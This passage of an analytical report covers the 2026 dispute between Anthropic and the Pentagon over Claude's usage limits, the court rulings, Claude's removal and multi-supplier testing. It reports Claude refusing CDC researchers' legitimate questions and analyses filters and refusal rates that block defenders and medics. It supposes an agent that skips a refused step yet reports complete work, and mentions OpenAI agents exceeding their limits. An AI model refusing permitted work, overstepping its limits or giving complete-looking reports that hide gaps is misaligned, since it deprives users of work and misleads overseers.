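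Retesting should compare the old and new models case by case, because the totals alone would not show the six new errors in the example. The California court describes a sensible procedure in which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model before approving it. They tested its security, gave it prompts that imitated real work, and compared its answers with baseline results and with people's answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. The account comes from Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut, and the results aren't public.

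A second supplier helps only if its model is already authorised, tested and connected. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, but staff could not use it there until 31 August. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the approval to months of security testing. A unit that lost its only model would need a manual fallback during a wait that long.

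### The limits Anthropic wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for military work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its terms.

When they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The California court noted that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential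 to national security, not a danger to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from every system.

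### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court distinguished the California ruling from its own case, rather than rejecting it, because the two laws define supply-chain risk differently.

| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
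|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk under the law? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims and got a permanent injunction | The Pentagon won by two votes to one |

The courts also interpreted the same events differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at the CDC and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms. The court thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear a refusal during an operation, with lives at stake. The California court pointed out that the CDC had been using the commercial version and that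 Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. It also found that, before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California injunction blocks the wider measures.

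### Who should decide what a model is for

The case for the government starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain one, but the public doesn't elect a software company. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier who can withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits.

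Anthropic defended its limits partly on grounds of reliability. Amodei wrote to Michael that they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise. An aircraft maker can likewise refuse to approve flights above the altitude it has tested. This argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, where an error can kill someone before anyone can correct it. On surveillance, Anthropic also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. Congress should decide whether the law is out of date, but a company can decline to take part in the meantime.

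The two positions are partly compatible. The government can decide which uses are lawful, a developer can decline to sell for some of them, and the government can then buy elsewhere. The California court said nobody disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its supplier, and Amodei had offered to help with a handover. The harder disagreement is over what the government may do to a company that declines. Anthropic says the appeals court's decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Michael replies that contractors who build weapons also need tools they can use for that work.

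### What the removal did to the work

The order also removed Claude from work on clinical notes, security alerts and fuel plans, which had nothing to do with either barred use. It could also apply to products that other companies had built on Claude, although Mondaq says contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. A supply-planning system that lost its model this way would need a new model and new tests.

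The removal took longer than planned. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models. He said that work on Maven, the military data platform run by Palantir, had moved "months ago". The Pentagon announced on 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's order, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC story reprinted by MyJoyOnline, reports that several people familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was part of Maven. This conflicts with Michael's account of Maven, and no public record shows which is right.

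Michael's later comments were narrower than the October announcement. When asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said the Pentagon was not using it for "war activities", supply-chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost that quotes his CNBC interview, does not list any remaining uses.

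No published evidence shows how the removal affected military work in any of the three fields. GenAI.mil users lost nothing on that portal, because it had never offered Claude. VA suspended its access to Claude on 3 March, but the court's account doesn't record whether clinicians had been using it. In cyber-defence, the loss may have been small at first. One of the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff kept using Anthropic's tools, including its Mythos models, throughout the dispute, and the California court cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos.

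The limited evidence comes mostly from Maven, which is used largely for intelligence. Michael said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision and gave no error rates. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that the slow removal showed these tools are not "plug and play".

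An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed features missing from GenAI.mil, such as inbox access and the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about Claude itself.

### Restrictions made for safety

A supplier may also restrict a model because it is too capable. In September 2026, OpenAI limited the strongest cyber features of its GPT-6 Astra model to selected users. Later that month, OpenAI announced a pause that included tool use by its most capable models, after incidents in which its agents exceeded their limits. There is no known public statement on whether military network defenders were among the selected users, whether the pause affected them, or whether it has ended.

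The pause would probably have mattered little to most users of ChatGPT Mil. The Pentagon's launch announcement, as reported by Vincent, described chat, files, projects and custom versions of the chatbot, with other features to follow. Someone drafting a supply memo may not need the most capable model or any tools. But an agent that searches network logs needs tools for every step, so a pause could stop it completely.

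Restricted access can also benefit armed forces. Anthropic briefed senior officials before releasing Mythos outside the company, launched it in April through a programme for defensive cyber work, and later gave government partners access. Military defenders could therefore get a powerful model before the public, if the supplier and the Pentagon were still willing to deal with each other.

Filters can block legitimate users because the same words can serve opposite purposes. A defender may ask for an input that triggers a software flaw to prove the flaw exists, while an attacker wants the same input to break in. A medic may ask what dose of a painkiller stops a patient's breathing so as to avoid giving that much. A filter that checks only the text has to allow both people or refuse both. A supplier that checks users' identities can loosen the filter for defenders and medics, but anyone who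 steals their log-in gets the looser filter too.

No measured refusal rate is public for military use in any of the three fields, and the California court's account doesn't include the number of CDC prompts that Claude refused. A supplier's overall refusal rate could be misleading anyway. Suppose a service receives a million legitimate requests, 5,000 of them from network defenders. If its filter refuses 1,000 of the defenders' requests and 1,000 of everyone else's, the overall refusal rate is 0.2 per cent, but the defenders' rate is 20 per cent.

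The chance of a refusal, like the chance of an error, grows with the number of steps an agent takes. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of refusing at each of 20 independent steps, it will refuse at least once in about 18 per cent of tasks. A doctor can see a refusal on the screen and look up the dose elsewhere, but an agent might skip the refused step and still produce a report that looks complete. The software should therefore list every refusal in the report.

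The appeals court's worry about refusals also applies to other suppliers. According to the California court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A supplier's agreement to an "all lawful uses" clause doesn't change how its model responds to a prompt, so the Pentagon should also measure how often ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok refuse real medical and defensive tasks.

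### Several suppliers on one portal

Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. His reasoning is sound, because the leading model changes often and a department with alternatives can negotiate harder and recover faster if a supplier withdraws its model.

Using several suppliers mostly adds testing work. Suppose the Pentagon tests ten important uses at 150 expert hours each and repeats the tests four times a year as models change. Testing one supplier's model would take 6,000 hours a year, or between three and four full-time experts. Testing models from three suppliers would take 18,000 hours, or ten experts. Staff also have to learn the typical errors of each model. A nurse who knows that one model tends to omit allergies may check those carefully but not notice when another model confuses the patient's history with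 that of the patient's mother.

Using several suppliers protects against fewer failures than their number suggests. Three models on one portal all become unavailable if the portal goes down, and several developers might restrict similar features after the same kind of incident.

Choosing one main model and one backup for each important use would take less work. If the contract fixed the backup's version, testers could examine it once a year and the main model four times. That would take 7,500 hours a year, the work of about four experts. Each unit could work with the backup for a day every few months, so its staff would know the backup's usual mistakes before they had to depend on it.
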